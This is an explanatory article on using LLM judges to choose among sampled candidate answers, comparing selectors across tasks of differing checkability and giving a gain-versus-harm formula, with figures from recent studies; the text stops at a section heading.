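# LLM judges in test-time search: when selecting among answers helps, by how checkable the task is

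## How generate-and-select works and where the judge comes in

A large language model (LLM) writes by randomly drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In generate-and-select methods, the model writes several answers, called candidates, and a selector chooses which one to return. The selector may be a program that runs tests, a count of votes, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or compares the candidates. These methods are part of a wider practice called test-time scaling or test-time search, which uses extra computation when the model answers, without changing its training.

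In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed that models can solve many more problems when given more attempts, but that picking out a correct answer can be difficult. They let models attempt the same problem up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues in which a fix must pass the project's tests, an open model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. A small model produced at least one correct solution for 82.9% of a set of mathematics word problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.44% in 10,000. Yet over that range, the accuracy of the methods for picking a final answer barely improved, with the largest gain being from 40.50% to 41.41%.

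### Ways to use several candidates

Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, takes the least compute of any selector. A program extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. This works only when answers are short enough to match, such as a number or an option letter, and not for essays, since even two good ones won't match word for word. Accuracy is also limited because, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *When More Sampling Hurts*). Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. The right answer sometimes wins by luck with five samples, but almost never with five hundred.

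Best-of-N replaces the count with a score. The selector rates each of the N candidates, and the system returns the highest-rated one. The rating may come from a reward model, a network trained to output a single quality number, or from an LLM judge that reads the answer and writes, say, a number from 1 to 5. Rating one candidate at a time is called pointwise scoring. Coarse scales cause ties. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found a tie rate of 27% for a standard LLM judge on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. To reduce ties, they averaged all the scores on the scale, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, so that 60% on a score of 17 and 40% on a score of 18 becomes 17.4. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the judge then ranked the successful one higher in 77.5% of cases, up from 73.1%.

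In pairwise scoring, the judge is given two candidates and picks the better one. The rationale is that a subtle error is easier to notice beside a solution that avoids it than in a solution read alone. The number of comparisons depends on how the candidates are paired. A round-robin, which compares every candidate with every other, takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten candidates, while a knockout tournament takes N−1, or 9.

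In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) run a knockout tournament among eight candidate answers. Five LLM judges vote on each match, each instructed to assess one aspect of the answers, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so each judge sees the pair in both orders. If its two verdicts conflict, the program assigns its vote at random. The candidate with more votes advances. With seven matches, five judges and two orders, choosing one answer takes 70 judge calls.

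Some designs fall between a bracket and a round-robin. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two neighbours in a random ring, then compare every candidate with only a few front-runners. With 20 candidates and three front-runners, this takes 74 comparisons, while a round-robin takes 190. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) use groups of four instead of a bracket. They shuffle the candidates into groups, have the judge score each group in a single call, reshuffle, and average the scores.

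All of these methods select among complete candidates, whereas beam search also uses the selector while the candidates are being written. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that includes beam search for mathematics and code. The model writes ten possible first lines of a solution, and the judge keeps five. The model then continues each of the five in two ways, making ten again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished and the judge picks one. Tree search is more general because it can also return to a branch it had set aside, or complete a branch several times to estimate how promising it is.

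Searching over partial answers saves the computation needed to finish hopeless attempts, but it makes the selector's mistakes harder to undo. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once the search has discarded every partial answer that leads to a correct one, no later computation can recover it. The judge's task also changes, because it must predict whether a partial answer will lead to a correct one instead of assessing a finished answer. A check that can establish whether a finished program is correct may be useless on its first ten lines, a point that *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes formally.

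### Coverage and headroom

Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one of the N candidates is correct. Many papers write it as pass@N. It is the accuracy a perfect selector would reach, and does not measure how well any actual selector performs.

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question five times and gives 12, 12, 15, 12 and 18, and the correct answer is 15. The question counts as solved under coverage, but the system still has to return one number. Taking the first candidate gives 12, and so does a majority vote. A judge that favors confident prose might return 18. A random pick returns 15 one time in five, which is no better than asking the model once if the model is right one time in five. In all of these cases the extra computation gains nothing, because it helps only if the selector can pick out the third candidate.

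Headroom is coverage minus the accuracy of the baseline answer, which is what the system would have returned without search. It is the most a selector can add by choosing from a fixed set of candidates. Methods that revise or merge answers can exceed it because they write new ones, and in beam search the selector's choices help determine which candidates exist. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) calls headroom the oracle gap and measures it on sets of five candidates. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the first candidate was correct 72.33% of the time and at least one of the five was correct 84.07% of the time, so headroom was 11.74 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, headroom was 3.03 points. All five candidates gave the same answer in 87.54% of the GPQA cases, so selection could not change the result in those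 cases.

Better models still leave room for selection to improve results. Buvanesh and colleagues note that on Terminal-Bench 4, counting any success in five attempts raises the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 points and that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 20.9. Kwok and colleagues pooled all the attempts on the public leaderboard of an earlier version, Terminal-Bench V2, and found that a perfect selector would reach 98.9%. That pool mixes many different systems, so the ceiling should be lower when all the attempts come from a single model.

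Selectors can miss most of the improvement available from sampling many answers. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers per question from one model on 120 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right 75.56% of the time, and coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer, was 91.67%. Majority vote reached only 78.33%. Choosing the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average gave 65.83%, about ten points below the accuracy of a single answer.

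JETTS measures its judges against the greedy answer, which a model produces by always taking the most likely next token. Greedy answers are often better than random samples. On a scale where the greedy answer scores 0 and a perfect selector scores 1, choosing at random among ten candidates scored −0.193. Four of the ten LLM judges that Zhou and colleagues tested also scored below zero, and the best scored 0.177. Those judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now old. The scale is still useful because it shows when a selector beats chance but does worse than using the greedy answer.

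Some papers use similar names for a quantity other than headroom. The generation-verification gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) is coverage minus the selector's accuracy. A large gap is therefore a sign of a poor selector, whereas large headroom means that selection has a lot of room to improve accuracy.

### Selecting and grading

Researchers use the word "judge" for two jobs, and an LLM can do either. The selector chooses among the candidate answers while the system runs, without the answer key. Afterwards, the grader measures how well the system did, usually with the answer key, a hidden set of tests, or a list of criteria.

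The JETTS datasets are graded in different ways. For most of the mathematics problems, a program compares the final answer with the key, but for one set, GPT-4o checks the whole solution against the reference answer. Code has to pass tests. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with no single correct response, GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own, and the score is the share of wins.

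Judging an answer is much easier with a reference answer to compare it to. Hariri and colleagues scored 104,160 answers to competition problems with and without one. A 3-billion-parameter model that saw the reference answer ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 98% of the time, while a 35-billion-parameter model that did not see it did so about 87% of the time. High accuracy in grading against a reference answer is therefore weak evidence that the same LLM would select well without one.

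On open-ended tasks, where there is no single correct answer, graders often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, adds up the weights of those it meets, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets a 5-point criterion, misses a 3-point one, and commits an error worth −2 scores 3 out of 8.

In some experiments the selector has access to part of what the grader uses, which affects how far the results apply in practice. The 56% that Brown and colleagues obtained on SWE-bench Lite is coverage under the benchmark's tests. It equals a working system's accuracy only if the system can run the same tests before it submits, and a programmer fixing a new bug may not have them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied medical and scientific questions with rubrics.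 They used separate models as selector and grader, which guards against the same model's biases affecting both selection and grading, but they gave the selector the grader's rubric. The selector had no model answer, but it did have a list of what a good answer should contain, which few users could supply for each question they ask.

### The claim about checkable tasks

A common view is that LLM judges help search most where answers are checkable, and that the gains shrink or even become losses where they aren't. Brown and colleagues made a mild version of this claim in 2024, writing that automatic checks in coding and formal proof turn higher coverage directly into better results, while the usual selection methods level off elsewhere. Earlier work had already found declines. Hariri and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which best-of-N with a reward model stopped improving and then got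 worse as candidates were added, because the highest score increasingly went to answers that the reward model overrated.

Whether a question has a right answer that informed people would accept is separate from whether the system can test a candidate answer while it runs, without the answer key, by executing, computing or proving something. The two often coincide, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. People often conflate them by describing checkability as a contrast between objective subjects, such as mathematics and science, and subjective ones, such as writing or advice.

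A task can have a definite correct answer without offering an automatic way to check a solution. Brown and colleagues found their well-known plateau on mathematics word problems, which have definite numerical answers, but the selectors had no way to test a solution. Similarly, each GPQA-Diamond question has one correct option, but no program can be run to check it. Hu found that LLM judges choosing among candidates on GPQA-Diamond lowered accuracy slightly, although with only 3 points of headroom they had little room to raise it.

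Even code is checkable only when the tests are available. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) covers problems from that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, where the model had no access to the official tests. Best-of-N selection by an LLM judge did much worse than selection by the actual scores.

The labels can also mislead in the other direction, because a task called open-ended may still be checkable. Guan and Du report their largest gains on a task they call open-ended, suggesting White's fourteenth move in a chess game. The comparison is loose, since it sets fractions of a pawn against percentage points of accuracy on the other tasks, but the improvement was considerable for the weakest of their three models, from 0.677 pawns with the best rival selector to 1.221 with theirs. This result does not clearly contradict the claim. A chess position may have several good moves and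 no single right one, but a chess engine can score any legal move, and Guan and Du graded the results that way. They could also have used the engine as the selector, but they used LLM judges instead.

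## Sorting tasks by how an answer can be checked

Anyone deciding whether to search should first ask what the selector can determine about a candidate answer without the answer key. A task's subject does not reliably show this, as the chess example illustrates.

### A ladder of checkability

Tasks form a rough ladder, with the most reliable checks at the top.

| What the selector can use | Example | What can still go wrong |
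|---|---|---|
| Executable tests or a formal proof | A function that sorts a list; a theorem written for a proof checker such as Lean | The tests miss a case, or the formal statement differs from what the user meant |
| Symbolic or numerical equivalence | An integral, which a program can check by differentiating the result | The problem offers nothing to compute against |
| A fixed answer that only an expert or a source can confirm | The final score of a basketball game in 2013 | The judge never learned the fact, or has it wrong |
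| A rubric | A law exam essay | The criteria don't cover the point on which two candidates differ |
| Bare preference | Which of two poems is better | Readers want different winners |

On the top two rungs, a program can often determine whether a candidate is right, or at least reject many wrong ones. An LLM judge is then needed only for a small part of the selection, such as choosing among the candidates that pass. On the three lower rungs, no program can check the answer, so the judge has to estimate how good each candidate is.

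Without a reference answer, an equivalence check has to compare the candidate's answer with the problem. If a candidate gives x sin x + cos x as an integral of x cos x, a program can differentiate it, get x cos x back, and accept the answer. A question about how many ways a committee can divide its work may have an equally definite answer, but there is no reverse step. A program could list every arrangement and count them, but that means solving the problem again, and it becomes impractical as the numbers grow.

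One task can also span several levels of checkability. An answer to a medical question may contain a dose calculation, a claim about a clinical trial, an explanation that a rubric could score, and a tone that some patients would like and others wouldn't. The level that matters for selection is the one on which the candidates differ. If all eight candidates have the dose right and differ only in tone, being able to check the arithmetic doesn't help choose among them.

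### Objective is not the same as checkable

The table below shows how having one right answer and being testable can combine.

| | The selector can test a candidate | The selector cannot test a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| There is one right answer | Does this function return the list in order? | How many people attended a village fair in 1783? |
| Many answers can be good | Does this sonnet keep its metre and rhyme scheme? | Which of two sonnets is more moving? |

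The attendance at a fair in 1783 is an objective fact, but a judge choosing among five different figures cannot calculate which is right. Unless it learned the figure in training or can look it up, it has to guess. The quality of a sonnet is more subjective, but a program with a pronouncing dictionary can check the form by counting lines and stresses and testing the rhymes. It will misjudge some deliberate irregularities. The program can discard the candidates that break the form, but it cannot pick the best poem from the rest.

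### How judge accuracy changes along the ladder

The clearest comparison varies the kind of answer within one subject, physics, which most people would call objective. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had LLMs mark work that people had already marked. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when judge and human put the answers in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On 771 answers to university exam questions, marked without a solution, the five judges' correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. On 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. On essays, the correlation was close to zero.

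GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the structured questions, so the results may overstate how well the judges would mark real students' work. The judges also seem not to have worked through the physics independently. When Yeadon and colleagues gave them a deliberately false solution to the school and textbook questions, the error of their average mark rose from 12.7% of the available marks to 31.6%. The rank correlation changed less, falling from 0.85 to 0.77.

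Scientific plots don't fit neatly into this ordering. Judges had no detailed mark scheme for them, only a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of a clear and correct plot, yet the rank correlation was above 0.83. The judges could see on the page whether the axes, units and labels were sensible, and they also saw the preceding notebook. A loosely worded rubric can work well if it refers to things a judge can observe.

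*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with people on several rubrics applied to the same answers. Three people and five LLM judges scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, which measured whether an answer met verifiable requirements of the task, the average correlation was 0.418 between a judge and a person and 0.474 between two people. The judge-person correlation was therefore 88% of the correlation between people, compared with 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations (invented claims).

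Mukherjee and colleagues class both of the weaker rubrics as subjective. This is debatable for hallucinations, because whether an answer contains an invented claim is usually a matter of fact. The low agreement fits at least as well with the top right cell of the table above, where there is a right answer but no way to test for it. The percentages are best taken as an illustration of the pattern, because the comparison has only one verifiable rubric and the panel of judges includes the old GPT-4.

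*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of more recent judges. The researchers showed 21 LLMs pairs of responses from 17 datasets and recorded how often each LLM chose the response labeled as better in the dataset. Guessing would give about 50%. The table shows the average across all 21 judges for seven of the datasets, along with the results for a weaker and a stronger judge.

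| Dataset | What the label reflects | Average of 21 judges (%) | Llama-4-Scout (%) | Kimi-K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Benchmark criteria, including correctness | 73.2 | 59.7 | 93.5 |
| PPE Best-of-K | Benchmark criteria, including correctness | 66.6 | 62.8 | 80.9 |
| IF-RewardBench | Following instructions | 54.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |
| Summarization | Human preference | 60.3 | 55.9 | 72.9 |
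| PPE Human Preference | Human preference | 63.8 | 66.2 | 69.7 |
| Arena Human Preference | Human preference | 60.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Arena Expert | Human preference | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.0 |

The averages understate the difference because some of the 21 judges are very small models. Replacing Llama-4-Scout with Kimi-K3 adds 34 points on JudgeBench, 6 on the Arena votes, and nothing on Arena Expert. A better judge seems to help most on tasks with a right answer. Summaries are an exception, with a gain of 17 points on human preferences, perhaps because a reader can compare a summary with its source.

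Cao and colleagues warn that their datasets don't divide cleanly into objective and subjective. Voters may prefer a response because it is correct, and some benchmarks mix several kinds of question. The JudgeBench figures come from only 154 pairs. A score of 60% on human votes may reflect inconsistency in the votes as much as the judge's ability, since a second voter might have chosen differently.

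### The generation-verification gap

The case for using an LLM judge rests on the idea that recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the accuracy of the answers a judge keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct and the judge keeps 50, of which 30 are correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A large gap by this definition means that selection helps, whereas a large gap as defined in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* does not.

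*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three sources of the gap. A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one. An aesthetic gap arises when someone can prefer writing that is better than their own. A factual gap arises when a fact is easier to recognize than to recall, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it from a list.

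An LLM can be a poor judge even when checking an answer takes far less computation than finding one. A program can easily check a completed sudoku grid, while solving a large grid can take enormous effort. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small puzzles and had each model judge its own solutions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles correctly, and filtering its solutions by its own judgments raised that by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen little sudoku checking in training. These models are old, but when a program can do the check, running it is still better than asking an LLM judge.

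Researchers dispute whether any gap exists for factual questions. Song and colleagues expected none, reasoning that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so having it check its answers adds little. They tested this on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, sampling 128 answers to each. Four Qwen-2 models gained less than one percentage point from filtering, although even the largest answered only 41% of the questions correctly and had plenty of room to improve.

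To control what the models had learned, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell whether a stated fact was true before they could produce it. This gap between recognizing and producing facts usually closed with enough training. It reopened when the models went on to learn unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to produce the old facts faster than the ability to recognize them. These results suggest that a model can at first neither state nor recognize a fact, then can recognize it but not reliably state it, and finally can do both.

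Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If one person proposes the right score and another a wrong one, and the two checks are independent, the model accepts only the right one 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of the time. It accepts only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and otherwise accepts both or neither. The models never reached the final stage for lottery numbers, which few documents repeat.

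Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts in Natural Questions are common enough for the gap to have closed. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 41%, unless the dataset consists mostly of facts that the model either knows well or doesn't know at all. A simpler explanation is that the two experiments tested different things. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, as happens in best-of-N when the same model generates and selects the answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers and did not test best-of-N. A model that misremembers a score as 98–95 may well accept that score when asked to check it, and rejecting a score that someone else has altered is probably easier.

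The basketball result shows that a factual gap can exist, but not that a judge could use it to choose among a model's own answers. Any gain should be largest for facts the model half knows. Facts that change over time bring a further risk. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models gave it when asked but still accepted the old one. A judge that scores candidates one at a time could therefore approve both.

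### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Some researchers hold that good LLM judges already agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, even on subjective tasks, leaving little room for improvement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) cites 2023 work in which GPT-4 came close to this level on chatbot responses. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) makes a stronger case, based on emotional support conversations. It puts the ceiling on agreement between human raters at a correlation of about 0.45 and reports about 0.84 for an ensemble of five LLM judges, which it describes as at or above the human ceiling.

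The 0.84 figure measures how consistent the judges are, not how well they agree with people. On a set of real support conversations, the correlation between judges and human ratings was about 0.40. That is close to the human figure of 0.45, which gives the view some support, but the human figure comes from other studies with other rubrics. Another statistic, which allows for tied ratings, was only 0.15, although it tends to be lower in general.

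Consistency is also easy to produce. Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges had to count things, which cut the spread between strong judges' scores by 85%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, on the two weaker rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but judges agreed much less with people. Adding judges to a panel moved its scores closer to the judges' shared view, not to the human one.

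Some claims that LLM judges reach human-level agreement may come from comparing the judges with the average of several raters, but comparing people with only one other person. An average is less noisy than a single person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. On task quality, the judges' correlation with human ratings was 0.418 when compared with one person and 0.519 when compared with the average of three. Two people correlate at 0.474 with each other, so using the average would make the judges look better than human.

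A judge can correlate with people more strongly than people correlate with each other, if their disagreement is random error. Suppose each person's score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and two people's scores correlate at 0.36. A judge that reported the true quality would correlate with either person at the square root of 0.36, or 0.60. A judge that correlated with people at 0.36 would be about as accurate as one person and could still improve a lot. Under the same assumption, dividing a judge's correlation with people by the square root of the correlation between people estimates its correlation with true quality. For the judges of Mukherjee and colleagues, this gives about 0.61 on task quality, 0.40 on hallucinations and 0.35 on linguistic acceptability.

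The assumption fails when experts apply different standards. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three Thai bar examiners mark the same 15 essay answers. They gave 26 LLM judges the same model answers and official marking rules. The examiners' agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three leading LLM judges reached 0.77. Almost all the difference came from three answers that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. The marking rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. On the other 12 answers, the examiners reached 0.73 and the LLM judges 0.79.

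None of the 26 LLM judges reproduced the strict examiner's reading, and 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. This doesn't prove that LLMs favour majorities, because the sample is tiny and only one examiner took the strict reading. Averaging the examiners' marks can also mislead. On one disputed answer, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, and the three leading judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The judges look almost perfect against that average, but no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7. Before a selector can choose between a careful answer with the wrong conclusion and a correct one without the citation, someone must decide which standard applies.

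All six of these raters noticed the missing citation, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Cao and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. In one example, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. One response explains that the model has no sense of time and offers help with setting an alarm, while the other promises the reminder. Seven people agreed that the first was more open about its limitations and the second more direct, but they split three to four on which was better, and the 21 LLM judges split ten to eleven.

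Even when two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of comparisons of a single quality. Agreement fell to 66% on whether the final answer was correct and 64% on factual accuracy. So judges disagree about preferences largely because they differ over which qualities matter most, while some of their disagreement about facts comes from differing over what is true.

Differences between judges and people over which qualities matter can be partly corrected. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons of single qualities and learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each quality. Average agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, rose from 62% to 79%, so disagreement among people was not what had limited it to 62%. Agreement rose only from 60% to 64% on the Arena votes, and it fell from 73% to 71% on JudgeBench.

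No such adjustment could be shown to work on the physics essays, because the five human markers barely agreed on which essays were better (their average rank correlation was 0.054). When Yeadon and colleagues showed the LLM judges example essays with their marks, the judges' marks moved closer to those people usually give, and the error of their average mark fell to 3.2 marks out of 100. But the judges ranked the essays no better than before. No one could use a benchmark built on those human marks to show that a selector helps, however good the selector was.

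## Working out what selection can gain and what it will cost

A judge affects the result only when it replaces the baseline answer. The gain is the number of wrong answers it replaces with right ones minus the number of right answers it replaces with wrong ones. A developer can't work out this gain from the judge's accuracy alone, but can estimate both numbers from a few hundred questions with known answers.

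### The gain formula

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and its baseline answer is right on 600. On another 150, the baseline answer is wrong but another candidate is right. Hu calls these questions recoverable, and their share of the total is the headroom. On the remaining 250, every candidate is wrong, so no selector can help.

Two rates then determine the outcome. The capture rate is the share of recoverable questions on which the selector picks a correct candidate. The harm rate is the share of questions already answered correctly on which it picks a wrong one.

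gain = (recoverable share × capture rate) − (already-correct share × harm rate)

With a capture rate of 50% and a harm rate of 5%, the selector fixes 75 answers and breaks 30, which raises accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Setting the gain to zero gives the highest harm rate the system can tolerate:

break-even harm rate = (recoverable share × capture rate) ÷ already-correct share

In this example, the break-even harm rate is 0.15 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 12.5%. This rate usually falls as the generating model improves, because there are fewer answers to fix and more to break. Suppose a better model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and leaves 40 recoverable. A judge that still fixes half of the recoverable answers and breaks 5% of the right ones now fixes 20 and breaks 45. Accuracy falls by 2.5 points, because the judge's 5% harm rate is above the new break-even rate of 2.2%.

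Hu's version of the formula counts only the questions on which the selector has a usable signal. If the tests don't run, or a program can't parse the judge's reply, the system returns the baseline answer, so selection neither fixes nor breaks anything. Capture and harm can be measured on the questions with a signal or on all questions, but the shares in the formula have to cover the same set of questions. A selector with a signal on a tenth of the recoverable questions might capture 80% of those, which is only 8% of all recoverable questions.

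### Code, mathematics and science compared

Hu measured these quantities on fixed sets of five candidates per question, written mainly by the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems, the baseline was the first candidate. Three runs gave 2,888 cases.

Hu compared four selectors. One ran the public tests that come with each problem, and another ran model-generated tests. The other two were LLM judges, one from the same model family as the generator and one a smaller model from a different family.

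| Selector on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Fixed | Broken | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 72.33 | – | – | – | – |
| Smaller LLM judge, different family | 74.31 | +1.97 | 175 | 118 | 5.65 |
| Generated tests | 75.03 | +2.70 | 80 | 2 | 0.10 |
| LLM judge, same family | 75.83 | +3.50 | 199 | 98 | 4.69 |
| Public tests | 80.47 | +8.14 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect selector | 84.07 | +11.74 | 339 | 0 | 0 |

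The public tests did no harm because a correct first candidate passes every valid test, which leaves no reason to reject it. They still missed about 31% of the recoverable cases, because a few tests can't catch every error and because in some cases no candidate passed them. Hu treats the 8.14 points as an upper bound for a deployed system, partly because the public tests may overlap with the tests used for grading. A check for overlap covered only 50 problems.

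Generated tests did much worse for two reasons. First, their verdicts on individual candidates were often wrong, matching the official results 53% of the time, compared with 93% for the public tests. Second, they often gave no usable signal. Generated tests existed in 77% of cases, and at least one candidate passed them in only 36%. In the other cases the system returned the first candidate, which kept harm close to zero but missed most of the recoverable answers.

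Before running the full comparison, Hu predicted that generated tests would beat LLM judges. They did beat the smaller judge, but the same-family judge scored 0.80 points higher than the tests, a difference within the margin of error. That judge fixed more than twice as many answers as the tests did, but it also broke 98, while the tests broke 2. A team that needs to avoid breaking working code might reasonably prefer the tests.

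In mathematics, Hu used 250 of the hardest competition problems from the MATH dataset, again in three runs. The best selector was a program that grouped algebraically equal answers, such as (x+1)² and x²+2x+1, and chose from the strongest group. It beat the baseline, an ordinary majority vote, by 4.67 points, correcting 39 wrong answers and making 4 correct ones wrong. The program counts votes better but doesn't check answers against the problem, so a widely shared mistake would still win.

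The LLM judges did worse than majority vote on the same problems. The same-family judge fixed 17 of the vote's errors and broke 41 of its correct answers, losing 3.20 points. The smaller judge fixed 20 and broke 34, losing 1.87 points. Part of the loss is because the vote was a better baseline than the first candidate, but Hu's figures imply that both judges also did worse than the first candidate, by about 1.9 and 0.5 points. A weak check that compared answers with the problem fixed none of the vote's errors and broke one correct answer.

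GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, is a good example to work through by hand. Three runs on its 198 questions gave 594 cases. The table compares the same-family judge's results on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

| Same-family LLM judge | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate correct | 2,089 of 2,888 (72.3%) | 283 of 594 (47.6%) |
| Recoverable | 339 (11.7%) | 18 (3.0%) |
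| Fixed (capture rate) | 199 (58.7%) | 5 (27.8%) |
| Broken (harm rate) | 98 (4.7%) | 15 (5.3%) |
| Break-even harm rate | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Gain (points) | +3.50 | −1.68 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the judge fixed five answers and 283 were already correct, so its break-even harm rate was 5 ÷ 283, or about 1.8%. It broke 15 correct answers, which is three times that rate. Its harm rate was only slightly higher than on LiveCodeBench, where it helped. The main difference was that GPQA-Diamond had only 18 recoverable answers. Even with its capture rate from LiveCodeBench, the judge would have fixed about 11 of them, fewer than the 15 it broke. A judge that captured all 18 would break even at a harm rate of 6.4%.

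The size of the loss is uncertain, since it is estimated from 20 changed results and the same questions recur in all three runs. The small headroom is also specific to this model and way of sampling. When Hu used a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, only 0.67% of cases were recoverable, because its five candidates agreed even more often.

Selection can be pointless on checkable tasks too, if there is little room to improve on the first candidate. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, the first candidate was correct on 138 or 139 problems in each run, and only four to six of the rest had a correct answer among the other candidates. Selecting with a flawless set of tests would have added at most 3.7 percentage points.

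An answer key makes GPQA-Diamond easy to grade but doesn't help a selector without access to it. The same was true on MATH, where selection by LLM judges lowered accuracy, while selection by a program that could reliably compare answers raised it.

### The same arithmetic for revising answers

Some systems ask a model to revise its answer instead of choosing among candidates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits this kind of self-correction into the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one. A revision can produce an answer that none of the candidates contained, so it could fix any wrong baseline answer. If revision fixes a share r of wrong answers and makes a share d of right ones wrong, it helps only when the baseline's error rate exceeds d ÷ (r + d).

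In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to questions about company accounts, counting the separate facts each answer needed. When a model did a general check and revision of its draft, it recovered 8.1% of the missing facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. By the rule, this improves the answer on average only if the draft gets more than 45% of the facts wrong. Their own method revises only drafts that it predicts will benefit, and limits which parts the model may edit. It recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, which lowers the threshold to about 13%. These figures are averages over three datasets and three models, so the thresholds are rough.

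Acting on the warnings of an accurate error detector can still make a system perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM critic to predict when an agent would fail at a task. Given one failing run and one successful run, the critic scored the failing one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. But when the critic interrupted agents with warnings or made them redo a step, one model's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell by about 26 points, because the interruptions made it fail in runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

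Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 tasks before using such a critic. In one trial, on simulated household tasks, interruptions rescued 12% of failing runs and derailed 56% of successful ones. At those rates, interrupting helps only if the agent would otherwise fail on more than 82% of tasks. The agent failed on 89%, so the rule predicted a small gain, and the full test found a gain of 2.8 points. The 56% estimate is shaky because so few runs succeeded.

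Sometimes the model's ability to correct wrong answers limits the gain. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) built a detector that flagged 540 of a model's 1,319 answers to grade-school math problems, and 87.6% of the flagged answers were wrong. Retrying them brought no significant improvement, because a second attempt corrected only 12.3% of wrong answers. Even if all 540 flagged answers had been wrong, retrying would have corrected only about 66. The model, LLaMA-2-7B, is old and weak, and a current one would probably correct more.

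### How quickly errors use up the gain

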